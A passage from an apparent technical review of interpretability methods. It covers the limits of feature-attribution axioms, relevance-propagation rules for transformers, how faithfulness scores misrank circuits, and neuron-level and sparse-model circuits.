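The third choice avoids the problem with mixing ordinary states, which is that it creates combinations that never occur in the data. But it can break the dummy axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi imagine a model that outputs y² and ignores x. In the data, (x, y) is almost always (1, 1) or (1, 2), equally often, and very rarely (5, 5), so the average output is about 2.5. On the rare example, knowing that x is 5 implies that y is 5 and the output is 25. Each variable therefore raises the expected output by 22.5 if it comes first and by nothing if it comes second. Averaging the two orders gives each variable 11.25, even though the model ignores x.

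The theorem still holds, since x is not a null player in this v, but satisfying the axioms for v no longer guarantees anything about the model. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model that predicted the progression of diabetes. The model did not use seven of its ten inputs, but all seven got non-zero scores. The same would happen with neurons whose activations are correlated, where a neuron that later layers do not use could get credit for another neuron's effect.

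Even with a fixed baseline, more than one method satisfies the usual axioms. For min(a, b) with a = 1, b = 3 and a baseline of 0, integrated gradients assign the whole output to a, the smaller variable, while the Shapley value assigns 0.5 to each. For (a + b)³ with a = 5 and b = 1, integrated gradients assign 180 to a and 36 to b, while the Shapley value assigns 170 and 46.

Researchers can settle the choice by adding another axiom, but they then have to decide which one. Proportionality, which requires the 5:1 ratio in the second example, leads to integrated gradients. Demand monotonicity leads to the Shapley value. It requires that if raising a variable never lowers the output, raising it never lowers that variable's score either. Sundararajan and Najmi found neither answer for the minimum clearly better.

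### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a score from any complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and the Shapley value with a fixed or random baseline, may give no information about how the output changes when one variable moves slightly. A test that uses only the score to decide between two kinds of local behaviour cannot be guaranteed to beat random guessing.

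One variable is enough to see why. Let x = 1, with a baseline of 0, and compare

F(x) = x
G(x) = min(3x, 2 − x)

Both functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both. Yet raising x slightly above 1 raises F and lowers G. The proof builds such pairs for any two local behaviours by changing the function between the input and the baseline, which affects the score but not the local behaviour. Linearity extends the argument to many variables, because a variable that acts alone must get the same score as if it were the only variable.

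The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the variable can take a continuous range of values around x, with at least part of the baseline outside the region in question. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave in any chosen way near x and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Large neural networks can represent such functions, but the theorem does not show that training produces them. The result is also worst-case, since the test must work for every model in the class.

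Two further results suggest that the problem also occurs outside contrived models. Bilodeau and colleagues studied the functions axⁿ − x, with n fixed at 2 or more and a drawn at random from a normal distribution. For a suitable baseline, a complete and linear score had the opposite sign to the slope at x = 1 with a probability between 25% and 50%. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tried to predict from the scores whether raising a variable would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that variable at all. Integrated gradients and Shapley values performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

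Complete scores compare an input with a baseline, so a defender can fairly argue that they were never meant to describe small changes. But Bilodeau and colleagues show that people use them that way. In one study of clinical trials, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. The scores also don't reliably predict what an ablation would do, since min(1, a + b) and ab get the same scores, but removing a leaves the first unchanged and reduces the second to zero.

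The theorem does not apply to single ablation, which is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model enough times to find out. This always works in principle but can take a lot of computation. They calculate that, with ten variables and a limit on how steep the function can be, about 20,000 runs detect a 1% change in the output over 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

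### How transformers break conservation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output as the total "relevance" and divides it up layer by layer in a single backward pass. In a linear layer, each input gets a share in proportion to its contribution. If two inputs add 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 8, they get 6 and 2. The total should stay the same in every layer, a property called conservation.

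Conservation requires attribution scores to add up to F(x), while completeness requires them to add up to F(x) − F(x′), where x′ is the baseline. The two totals are equal only if F(x′) = 0, but *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) treats conservation as another name for completeness.

Gradient times activation with a zero baseline conserves relevance in a ReLU network without biases, because multiplying z by the slope of ReLU gives back exactly ReLU(z). With SiLU, this is no longer true:

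| z | SiLU(z) | z times the slope of SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| −1.28 | −0.28 | 0.00 |
| −5 | −0.03 | 0.13 |

SiLU reaches its minimum of −0.28 at an input of −1.28. The slope there is zero, so gradient times input attributes none of the activation to the input. At −5, gradient times input has the wrong sign and is four times too large in magnitude. Dense activations therefore break conservation at neurons with negative inputs, whose output ReLU would have set to zero.

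Normalisation does more damage. Take the stream (3, 4) again, which RMSNorm divides by 3.54, so that its first coordinate becomes 0.85. Multiplying each entry by its gradient gives the 3 a score of 0.54 and the 4 a score of −0.54, for a total of zero. The total has to be zero because doubling both entries would leave the normalised vector unchanged. Ali and colleagues proved that LayerNorm keeps only this share of the relevance:

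1 − Var(x) / (ε + Var(x))

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 survives. The final normalisation makes the scores in the final stream nearly cancel out, however large the logit is.

Attention causes a third break because a head's output depends on each token twice, through the value vectors and the attention weights. Under simplifying assumptions, Ali and colleagues showed that the total attribution changes by an amount that depends on the covariance between the tokens' attention scores and their vectors. Since the scores are computed from those vectors, this covariance is rarely zero.

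### Rules that restore the total

The remedy is to treat some quantities as constants during the backward pass. The forward pass, and therefore the output, stays the same. Ali and colleagues introduced the rules for normalisation and attention. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out, early versions of LRP for transformers had no rule for the activation functions in the MLPs. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, combine rules for all of these operations:

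| Operation | Rule |
|---|---|
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm | Hold the scale constant |
| GELU or SiLU | Hold the factor that multiplies z constant |
| Attention | Hold the attention weights constant |
| Product of a gate and its partner | Give each factor half of the relevance |

In the normalisation example, holding 3.54 constant gives the 3 a score of 0.85 and the 4 a score of zero, which add up to the normalised coordinate. Direct logit attribution relies on the same step. With SiLU, an input of −1.28 now gets a score of −0.28, the neuron's actual activation. We need the half rule because gradient times activation counts a product twice, as it did with ab. Halving both scores gives 0.5 and 0.5, the same as the Shapley value. Arora and colleagues proved that with these rules the total stays the same from layer to layer.

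Ali and colleagues tested their two rules on classifiers of text, images and molecules. On film reviews, they began with a sentence of unknown tokens and restored the real ones in order of relevance, measuring the average probability of the correct class as they did so. Random order scored 0.664 and gradient times activation 0.847. The attention rule alone raised this to 0.855, the normalisation rule alone to 0.907, and both together to 0.908. The rules also brought the total relevance much closer to the model's output, and the small remaining differences were probably due to bias terms.

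RelP uses the rules to estimate what would happen if a component's activation came from another prompt. Attribution patching multiplies the change in activation by the gradient, and RelP replaces that gradient with the coefficient from the backward pass with constants. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods' estimates with the effects of actually replacing activations, using 100 IOI prompts in which the two names swapped roles. For the MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did better in the seven other models, and both methods need two forward passes and one backward pass. Since Baroni and colleagues found that attribution patching was no better in a GPT-2 without LayerNorm, the rules for the other operations may account for much of the improvement.

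RelP's scores add up to the change in output only with a zero baseline, so completeness doesn't explain its accuracy here. When the baseline comes from another prompt, the coefficients are still computed from the original run and may not fit the other one. For example, if the output is the product ab, suppose a = 2 and b = 1 in the original run and both are 1 in the other. The half rule assigns a coefficient of 0.5 to a, so the score for a is −0.5 when it falls from 2 to 1, and the score for b is 0 because b doesn't change. The scores total −0.5, but the output falls by 1.

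### Scores that add up can still be wrong

Conservation alone is a weak requirement. Dividing the logit equally among all components would satisfy it, even though dummy components would then get the same score as the rest. A rule that restores the total can still give components the wrong shares, and the attention rule often does.

Holding the attention weights constant ignores components that only affect those weights, such as the heads that reduce the name movers' attention to "John" in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Changing such a component alone can change the output, but its score through the name movers is zero. The rule therefore breaks the sensitivity axiom, even though the scores still add up to the correct total.

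AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to correct this. It gives half of a head's relevance to the value vectors and the other half to the attention weights, and then passes that second half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, showed that splitting relevance in this way breaks implementation invariance. Their example is the product of 2, 3 and 4, which is 24:

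| Method | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, computed as (2 · 3) · 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Halving, computed as 2 · (3 · 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Single ablation | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Changing the order of multiplication doesn't affect the output, but it changes which number gets the largest share of the attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi had made the same point about applying the Shapley value one layer at a time. You and colleagues tested the effect in a small trained attention network without softmax. They built two versions with the same weights but a different order of multiplication, and the AttnLRP scores of the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79.

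They then compared several methods with the ablation of one token at a time in a BERT model they had trained to classify film reviews. They also removed tokens cumulatively, once from the most relevant down and once from the least relevant up, and measured the gap between the two results. A larger gap means a better ranking.

| Method | Correlation with single ablation, short reviews | Long reviews | Gap, short reviews | Gap, long reviews |
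|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights held constant | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Single ablation | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

On short reviews, holding the attention weights constant agrees much better with single ablation than AttnLRP does, even though it ignores what determines those weights. You et al. attribute this to errors in AttnLRP's approximation of the softmax. But single ablation is a doubtful standard. On long reviews, its ranking has less than half the gap of either LRP method, probably because words in a long review often repeat the same evidence, and removing them one at a time misses this. You et al. also removed tokens by masking them, which shifts attention to the remaining tokens.

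Integrated gradients satisfy all six axioms for inputs, yet they have the worst results in the table. On long reviews, removing the tokens they ranked highest did less harm than removing those they ranked lowest. A poor baseline or an inaccurate estimate of the integral may partly explain this, and the axioms don't rule out either problem.

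## Can a faithfulness score prefer the worse circuit?

Researchers use faithfulness scores to judge and compare circuits, and automated search methods use similar scores to decide which connections to keep. When a score ranks a worse circuit above a better one, a more thorough search won't help, because it will discard the better circuit even after finding it. Geng and colleagues measured how often this happens and found such reversals in all 14 tasks they examined, although many involved circuits that were almost equally good.

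### Comparing circuits of equal size

Both circuits in each comparison have the same number of connections (or attention heads, in one task), so neither has the advantage of keeping more of the model. Geng and colleagues give every circuit two scores. One of them, F, is the faithfulness score they want to test. It is the negative KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's, averaged over 100 prompts, so higher is better. They compute F separately with resample, mean and zero ablation.

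Q is the criterion. It is the share of cases in which the circuit gives the same answer as the model, mistakes included, on 100 other prompts. Q always uses resampling, with replacement activations from three different prompts. F misranks a better circuit B and a worse circuit W when

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

Four tasks use published circuits from pretrained models: IOI, Python documentation completion, three-letter acronyms and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", and any later year counts as correct under Q. The other ten tasks come from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers whose mechanisms are known by design.

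### Edited circuits

To keep search methods out of the first experiment, Geng and colleagues edited the known circuits at random. They swapped between one connection and three quarters of a circuit for connections outside it, which gave up to 180 circuits and 16,110 pairs per task. These are the shares of pairs that F misranked on the pretrained models:

| Task | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
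| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

With zero ablation, the score was no better than a coin toss for choosing between Greater-Than circuits, misranking about half of the pairs. In the misranked pairs, the better-scoring circuit's Q was on average 25.5 percentage points lower than the other circuit's.

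The clearest failure comes from an InterpBench model. Its true circuit agrees with the model on 99.9% of answers, while 30 edited versions, each with three quarters of the connections swapped, agree on only 11% on average. All 30 still scored higher than the true circuit under zero ablation, but none did under resample or mean ablation.

Geng and colleagues compared edited IOI circuits with the published one. When the score used the KL divergence, F misranked 33.9% of these pairs with mean ablation and 3.9% with zero ablation. Nearly all the failures with mean ablation involved circuits in which 5–20% of the connections had changed. When the score used the logit difference, which rewards a circuit for outperforming the model, the rates were 5.0% with mean ablation and 78.9% with zero ablation. Because the result depends on the metric, the IOI comparison is poor evidence that mean ablation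 is generally worse than zero ablation.

### Circuits from automated search

Geng and colleagues then ran four published search methods 30 times on each task, which produced 1,680 circuits. They compared only circuits that the same method had found for the same task:

| Models | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained (4 tasks) | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| InterpBench (10 tasks) | 8.7% | 12.0% | 28.9% |

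With resampling, misranking on the pretrained models ranged from 13.2% to 24.4%, depending on the search method. Misranking was more common than with edited circuits, probably because the pretrained models' circuits were closer in quality and so harder to rank. One method's circuits averaged a Q of 98.1% on IOI and 99.7% on Greater-Than.

The mistakes are also smaller with resampling. Among the 959 pairs from pretrained models that F misranked with resampling, the median loss in Q was 0.67 points, and only 36 pairs lost five points or more. In three of the four tasks, Q is based on 300 answers per circuit, so 0.67 points is a difference of two answers. Another set of test prompts might well reverse the order of many of these pairs. The losses with zeros are harder to attribute to the choice of prompts, since 506 of 2,192 misranked pairs lost at least five points.

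### What the criterion measures

Because Q uses resampling, a circuit that performs well with resampled activations has an advantage on both Q and the resampling version of F. The lower misranking rate for resampling therefore results partly from the experiment's design. The experiment shows that rankings change with the replacement value, but not which value gives the best ranking.

The misrankings under resampling also need a different explanation, because F and Q then run the circuits under the same kind of replacement. They differ in the prompts and in what they count. Suppose the model gives two names probabilities of 55% and 45% on one prompt, and 95% and 5% on another:

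| | First prompt | Second prompt | Average KL divergence | Same answer as the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 55%, 45% | 95%, 5% | | |
| Circuit 1 | 48%, 52% | 95%, 5% | 0.005 | 1 of 2 |
| Circuit 2 | 55%, 45% | 70%, 30% | 0.100 | 2 of 2 |

F ranks circuit 1 above circuit 2, while Q reverses the order. This counts as a misranking, though circuit 1 is arguably more faithful. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the measures can disagree like this, but point to the larger losses as evidence that such disagreement isn't the full explanation. Among the edited circuits from pretrained models, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings under resampling involved a loss of at least five points.

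As Geng and colleagues say, agreement in behaviour also does not establish that a circuit is the model's mechanism. In the four-neuron ReLU network, the pathway of a and d would get a perfect score for agreement even though d is dead in the full network. A circuit with a high Q relative to another may still be a bad one, since the published circuit for Python documentation agrees with its model only 34.0% of the time. Comparisons with the true InterpBench circuits avoid this problem, which makes them the strongest part of the study.

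### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to context distortion, their term for the change that replacement makes to a circuit's inputs. A circuit that still performs well under this change can outscore one that matches the model better.

Suppose a model outputs x. One circuit outputs x · g, where g is a signal from outside the circuit that is 1 on every prompt, and a second circuit outputs 0.8x. Resampling leaves g at 1, so the first circuit matches the model exactly. Zero ablation sets g to 0, so the first circuit outputs 0 and the second looks better. Restoring g alone reverses the ranking, which also suggests that the first circuit should have included the source of g.

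To test this explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs from the search results that differed in Q by at least half a point and that F misranked on both sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged but gave some of the outside connections their values from the model's ordinary run on the same prompt. They grouped these connections by the component that receives them and tried ten random selections of 80% of the groups. They then tried selections of 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%. If a larger selection had worked, they drew the smaller ones from it. They counted a reversal only if the same selection also worked on the held-out prompts.

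This reversed the ranking in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 that used resampling. Restoring 5% of the groups was enough to reverse it in 60 cases. The typical successful selection at that level restored 17 connections, all leading into one component.

Because the reversals carried over to new prompts, they are good evidence that the replaced signals affect the ranking. But the search allowed up to 50 attempts per case, and Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls. Restoring most of the signals also brings both circuits close to the full model, where small differences can decide which one ranks higher, and may supply information that a circuit could not compute for itself. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would be a useful control. If it reversed those just as often, the 96 reversals would be weak evidence of why the original rankings were wrong. Context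 distortion can change which circuit ranks higher, but the experiment does not show what share of misrankings it causes.

### The prompts on which circuits do worst

A circuit can also have a good average score but fail badly on some prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for such prompts in three published circuits. For each circuit, they paired every one of 1,000 inputs with every one of 1,000 replacement inputs and measured the KL divergence between the model and the circuit on all million pairs. In a second test, they used replacement inputs that more closely matched the originals. For IOI, they changed the names but kept the object and place.

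| Circuit | Average, unmatched | Worst, unmatched | Average, matched | Worst, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

If a model is certain of its answer, a divergence of 8.83 means the circuit gives that answer a probability of about 1 in 7,000. In one of the worst matched cases for IOI, Jacob gives Stephen a necklace. The model correctly predicts "Stephen", but the circuit predicts "Jacob".

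The unmatched test is harsh because the replacements also carry false information about the object and place. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend it on the grounds that neither detail should affect the choice of name if the published explanation is right. That is a fair challenge to the explanation, but spoofing probably causes some of the damage. Even in the matched test, the replacement sentence contained one of the original names in four of the ten worst cases they list, including the one with Jacob.

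They noticed that the IOI circuit did especially badly when the object was a kiss or a necklace, and suggested that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. This is a guess, since the dataset has only eight objects and a basketball also appears in several of the worst cases. The Greater-Than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst unmatched cases, its most probable answer was the same as the model's.

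They also calculated how many samples are needed to bound such failures. It takes about 1,300 independent samples to bound the 95th percentile of the divergence with 95% confidence and a margin of one percentile, and about 31,000 to bound the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a much smaller margin. A score based on 100 prompts therefore gives little information about rare failures.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

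In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) ran three strict tests on six circuits. Two of the circuits came from transformers compiled from known programs, and both passed every test. The other four had been found in trained transformers: the IOI, Greater-Than and Python documentation circuits, and an induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences.

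The equivalence test requires a circuit to do better than the model on 40–60% of prompts. All four circuits from trained models failed. The IOI circuit did better on 24% of prompts and the others on 3–10%. The test doesn't measure the size of errors, so a circuit whose logit difference was always 0.01 below the model's would fail, while one with large errors in both directions could pass.

In the independence test, Shi and colleagues removed the circuit and checked whether the remaining model's performance on each prompt was still related to the full model's. Only the induction circuit passed, meaning that they detected no relation. They did not measure how often the test would miss one.

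The minimality test checks whether a circuit contains unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, then removed one of the path's edges to measure the effect of removing an irrelevant edge. Every edge in a minimal circuit should matter more than most of these random edges. The induction circuit passed, while the IOI and Greater-Than circuits failed. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and 50% of the Greater-Than circuit's with little effect on faithfulness. Their results for the Python documentation circuit are inconsistent. They report in the main text that it passed, but in an appendix that fewer than half of its edges were significant.

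Despite these failures, the circuits are not arbitrary, because the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. But if a researcher can remove a fifth of the IOI circuit's edges without making it less faithful, the faithfulness score alone is not enough to determine which edges belong in the explanation.

### One behaviour, many circuits

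Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations pass the usual tests in networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 always gave the right answer.

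They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. A network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which are different algorithms with the same output. The 85 circuits had 45,543 interpretations that were consistent with their neurons' activations, an average of 535.8 per circuit. When Méloux and colleagues trained more networks on simple logic tasks, none had exactly one interpretation, and the median number rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five.

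The test was easy, since the circuits only had to give the right answers for four combinations of inputs. Two circuits can also be counted separately when they differ only by a superfluous connection. But Méloux and colleagues report that most of the explanations were incompatible with one another, and that preferring the simplest did not narrow them to one.

It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Networks trained on several logic tasks at once had fewer interpretations, so a model that does many tasks may also have fewer, but larger networks had more. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone, although that part was tiny. They accept that the problem might disappear in large models, but argue that someone would have to show why.

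One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets researchers predict and control the model. Wu and colleagues relied partly on this argument to defend distributed alignment search in the dispute over dormant pathways. The argument is reasonable if the goal is to change an output on prompts like those already tested, but it isn't enough to show that the model has no other way of producing the behaviour.

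### When do two models share a circuit?

The same uncertainty affects claims that two models use the same circuit. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They listed the ten highest-scoring attention heads in an ordinary model and in one where 75% of the weights were zero. They measured overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

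The average overlap was 0.666, about what two lists sharing eight heads would give. However, many heads had equal scores, and the program had broken these ties by taking the heads in a fixed order. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, keeping the same models, circuits and scores, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about one shared head in every two comparisons.

Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an overlap of 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected from random selection weighted by the groups' scores. High overlaps should also be compared with a random baseline. Repeated extractions from the same model had an overlap of 0.78–0.80, but in the sparse model random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75–0.77. Sheng and Fu therefore recommend reporting the extraction rule, the tie-breaking method and a random baseline with any claim about a circuit.

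Some of Sheng and Fu's findings were more stable. Different ways of extracting a circuit agreed on which training conditions produced larger circuits, though this did not show that they had found the same components. Sheng and Fu also identified components that were in the circuits for proofs combining several rules but not in the circuits for the separate rules. Removing these components from the sparse model lowered its accuracy on the combined proofs from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94.0%, depending on the task, while its accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher.

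## Can a small circuit be faithful when every neuron is active?

In a language model that uses SiLU, almost every neuron has a non-zero activation on every token. But a neuron can be active without affecting which answer the model gives, so dense activations do not show that the causes of a behaviour are spread over many neurons. A circuit that keeps 200 neurons may therefore be faithful even though it leaves out hundreds of thousands of active ones.

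### Active neurons and neurons that matter

A hypothetical layer of 1,000 neurons determines whether a sentence continues with "are" or "is". After any subject, 990 of the neurons output 0.1 each, and a fixed offset of −99 cancels their total. The other ten each output 0.2 after a plural subject and −0.2 after a singular one, so the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" comes to 2 or −2. Every neuron is active on every sentence, but these ten account for the whole difference in output between singular and plural subjects.

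Replacing the other 990 neurons with their averages changes nothing, so mean ablation gives a perfect circuit of ten neurons. Replacing them with zeros leaves only the offset and the ten neurons, which add up to −97 or −101, so the answer is always "is". This layer therefore has a small circuit only if the circuit doesn't also have to supply the fixed part of the output.

Exact zeros don't guarantee a small circuit either. If 93% of the 14,336 neurons in a layer are zero on some token, about 1,000 are still active, and all of them could contribute equally to the answer.

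The size of a circuit also depends on which units are counted. In Llama 3.1 8B, each neuron's activation multiplies a column of W₂ with 4,096 entries, so changing one neuron changes nearly every entry of the MLP's output. That counts as one change if the units are neurons, but as thousands if they are output entries.

### Subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues compared both kinds of unit on subject–verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "have" to "has". Using 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, they scored each unit with integrated gradients and kept the highest-scoring ones. They then replaced the other units' activations with their averages and measured the logit difference on 40 new pairs. They counted the same neuron at two token positions as two units.

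Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. They suggest that this is because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons more likely to have distinct roles. When they switched to scoring neurons with RelP, about 200 were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and circuit completeness, in a model with 458,752 neurons at every token position.

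Many of these neurons also have plausible roles. In a circuit of 500 neurons for sentences like the one about the secretaries, the neurons at the subject and the word after it were generally in the middle layers and encoded whether the noun was plural. Those at the last word before the verb were in very late layers and encoded the form of that verb.

In an appendix, Arora and colleagues repeated the evaluation with zeros instead of averages, after scoring the neurons on single sentences rather than pairs. Neurons still gave the smallest circuits, and RelP still did better than integrated gradients, so the advantage of neurons over other units does not depend on mean ablation. However, the same 200 neurons might not be enough with zeros, because they would also have to make up for whatever the averages had supplied.

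### What the 200 neurons leave out

As in the IOI test, the averages still carry the information that all the sentences share, here that a verb comes next. Half the sentences have singular subjects and half have plural, so the averages favour neither form of the verb. The 200 neurons therefore explain how the model chooses between the singular and plural forms of a verb, but not why it predicts a verb.

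Some researchers consider this an advantage. Caples, who builds circuits for tasks such as completing code, uses mean ablation so that a circuit contains only what changes between examples. A circuit for Python code can then leave out everything that marks the text as Python.

The explanation also leaves out the attention heads. Arora and colleagues replaced only MLP activations in this test, so the heads kept running and could still carry information from the subject to the position before the verb. The score subtracts whatever the model achieves this way, so even a circuit with a perfect score does not explain that part of the behaviour, or how the heads find the subject.

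A list of neurons also does not show how they are connected. When Arora and colleagues pruned connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Another experiment left the rest of the model intact, so it gives a different kind of evidence. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful. They sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a constant. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, produced the capitals of other states.

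The constants ranged from −4 to 4, and the larger ones may have pushed the neurons outside their normal range. A gentler test scaled a single "say a capital" neuron by 0 to 2, which could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. This is good evidence that the neuron matters in the intact model, but not that it and the other 22 neurons fully explain the answer.

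### A model with eight active neurons per layer

Researchers can also build a model in which few neurons are active. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons and computes

V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

where TopK keeps the eight largest activations and sets the others to zero. At most 40 of the model's 40,960 neurons are therefore active on any token.

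For each of 16 prompts, they searched for a small set of neurons that preserved the probability of the next word when they set all the others to zero. Their faithfulness score is the circuit's probability divided by the full model's, without subtracting a floor. For circuit completeness, they divide the probability that remains after removing the circuit by the full model's. With 20 neurons, faithfulness averaged 1.01 and the median completeness score was 0.12, but some predictions largely survived the removal of their circuit:

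| Next word | Full model's probability | Faithfulness, 20 neurons | Completeness, 20 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| better | 99.7% | 1.000 | 0.003 |
| eat | 98.3% | 1.010 | 0.142 |
| chase | 81.5% | 1.112 | 0.338 |
| mirror | 99.9% | 1.000 | 0.625 |
| door | 99.9% | 0.906 | 0.711 |

Korznikov and colleagues take the high completeness scores as a sign of redundant pathways. The clearest case is "She brushed her hair and looked in the", which the model completes with "mirror". Keeping only three neurons preserved 96% of the original probability, yet removing those three still left 90% of it.

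Ratios of probabilities make this look more like pure redundancy than it is. The full model's odds in favour of "mirror" are about 1,000 to 1. They fall to about 24 to 1 with only the three neurons, and to about 9 to 1 without them. Either part of the model is enough to make "mirror" by far the most likely word, but at much lower odds than in the full model. A score based on logits would show both drops in the odds.

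The comparison with chance is also weak. Removing the 11-neuron circuit cut the probability of "eat" to a fifth, whereas removing 11 random neurons barely changed it. But the prompt has about ten tokens, so at most about 400 neurons, or 1% of the total, were active on it, and a random set of 11 will usually contain none of them. Drawing the random sets from the active neurons would be a fairer test.

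### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Researchers usually want to explain a model that already exists, and they can try to make the description sparse instead of the model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the kind of network in the Gemma-2-2B test, rebuilds an activation vector x from a few features:

x̂ = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

W_enc turns x into a much longer vector, TopK keeps the few largest entries, and W_dec combines the corresponding features into x̂, an approximation of x. A transcoder usually has the same form, but it takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. It is meant to approximate the computation that produces the output, whereas an SAE describes the output itself.

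In an ordinary model, nobody knows which features are the right ones. In the sparse transformer, the MLP's output is a sum of at most eight known vectors, one for each active neuron. Korznikov and colleagues could therefore check whether an SAE and a transcoder recover those vectors. They gave both methods 8,192 features, eight of them active at a time, to match the layer exactly. The SAE's normalised squared error was 0.038 and the transcoder's was 0.01.

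Those errors are small, but the features were often wrong. The average cosine similarity between each neuron's true output vector and the closest learned feature was 0.465 for the SAE and 0.709 for the transcoder, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The transcoder still did better when its sparsity rule no longer matched the layer's. An accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that the model uses the learned features.

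The reconstruction error also causes a problem for ablation. If a researcher runs the model on x̂ instead of x, the circuit describes a slightly different model. Adding the error back restores the original activations, but part of the explanation is then a vector that nobody can interpret. Arora and colleagues included error terms in their SAE circuits when they scored highly enough. They prefer neurons partly because neurons have no such error, and RelP made the neuron circuits about as small as the SAE circuits.

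Neurons can be harder to interpret, however. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer of 8,192. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of a typical dense neuron's association with the sparse layer. One dense neuron combined responses to body parts, expressions of time and two other unrelated patterns. A circuit of dense neurons may therefore be small and exact but hard to describe in words.

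Sparse descriptions can also get the steps of a computation wrong. A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature detected in one layer contribute directly to the outputs of later MLPs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this method on a small logical model whose mechanism is known. The transcoder can replace a multi-step chain with a sum of one-step connections that gives the same output. For the question about Dallas, its explanation might connect "Dallas" directly to "Austin" even if the model first identified Texas. The paper also reports evidence of the same problem in real language models.

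### Transformers with sparse weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, so each neuron has few connections. At the points where the researchers limited activations, about a quarter are non-zero.

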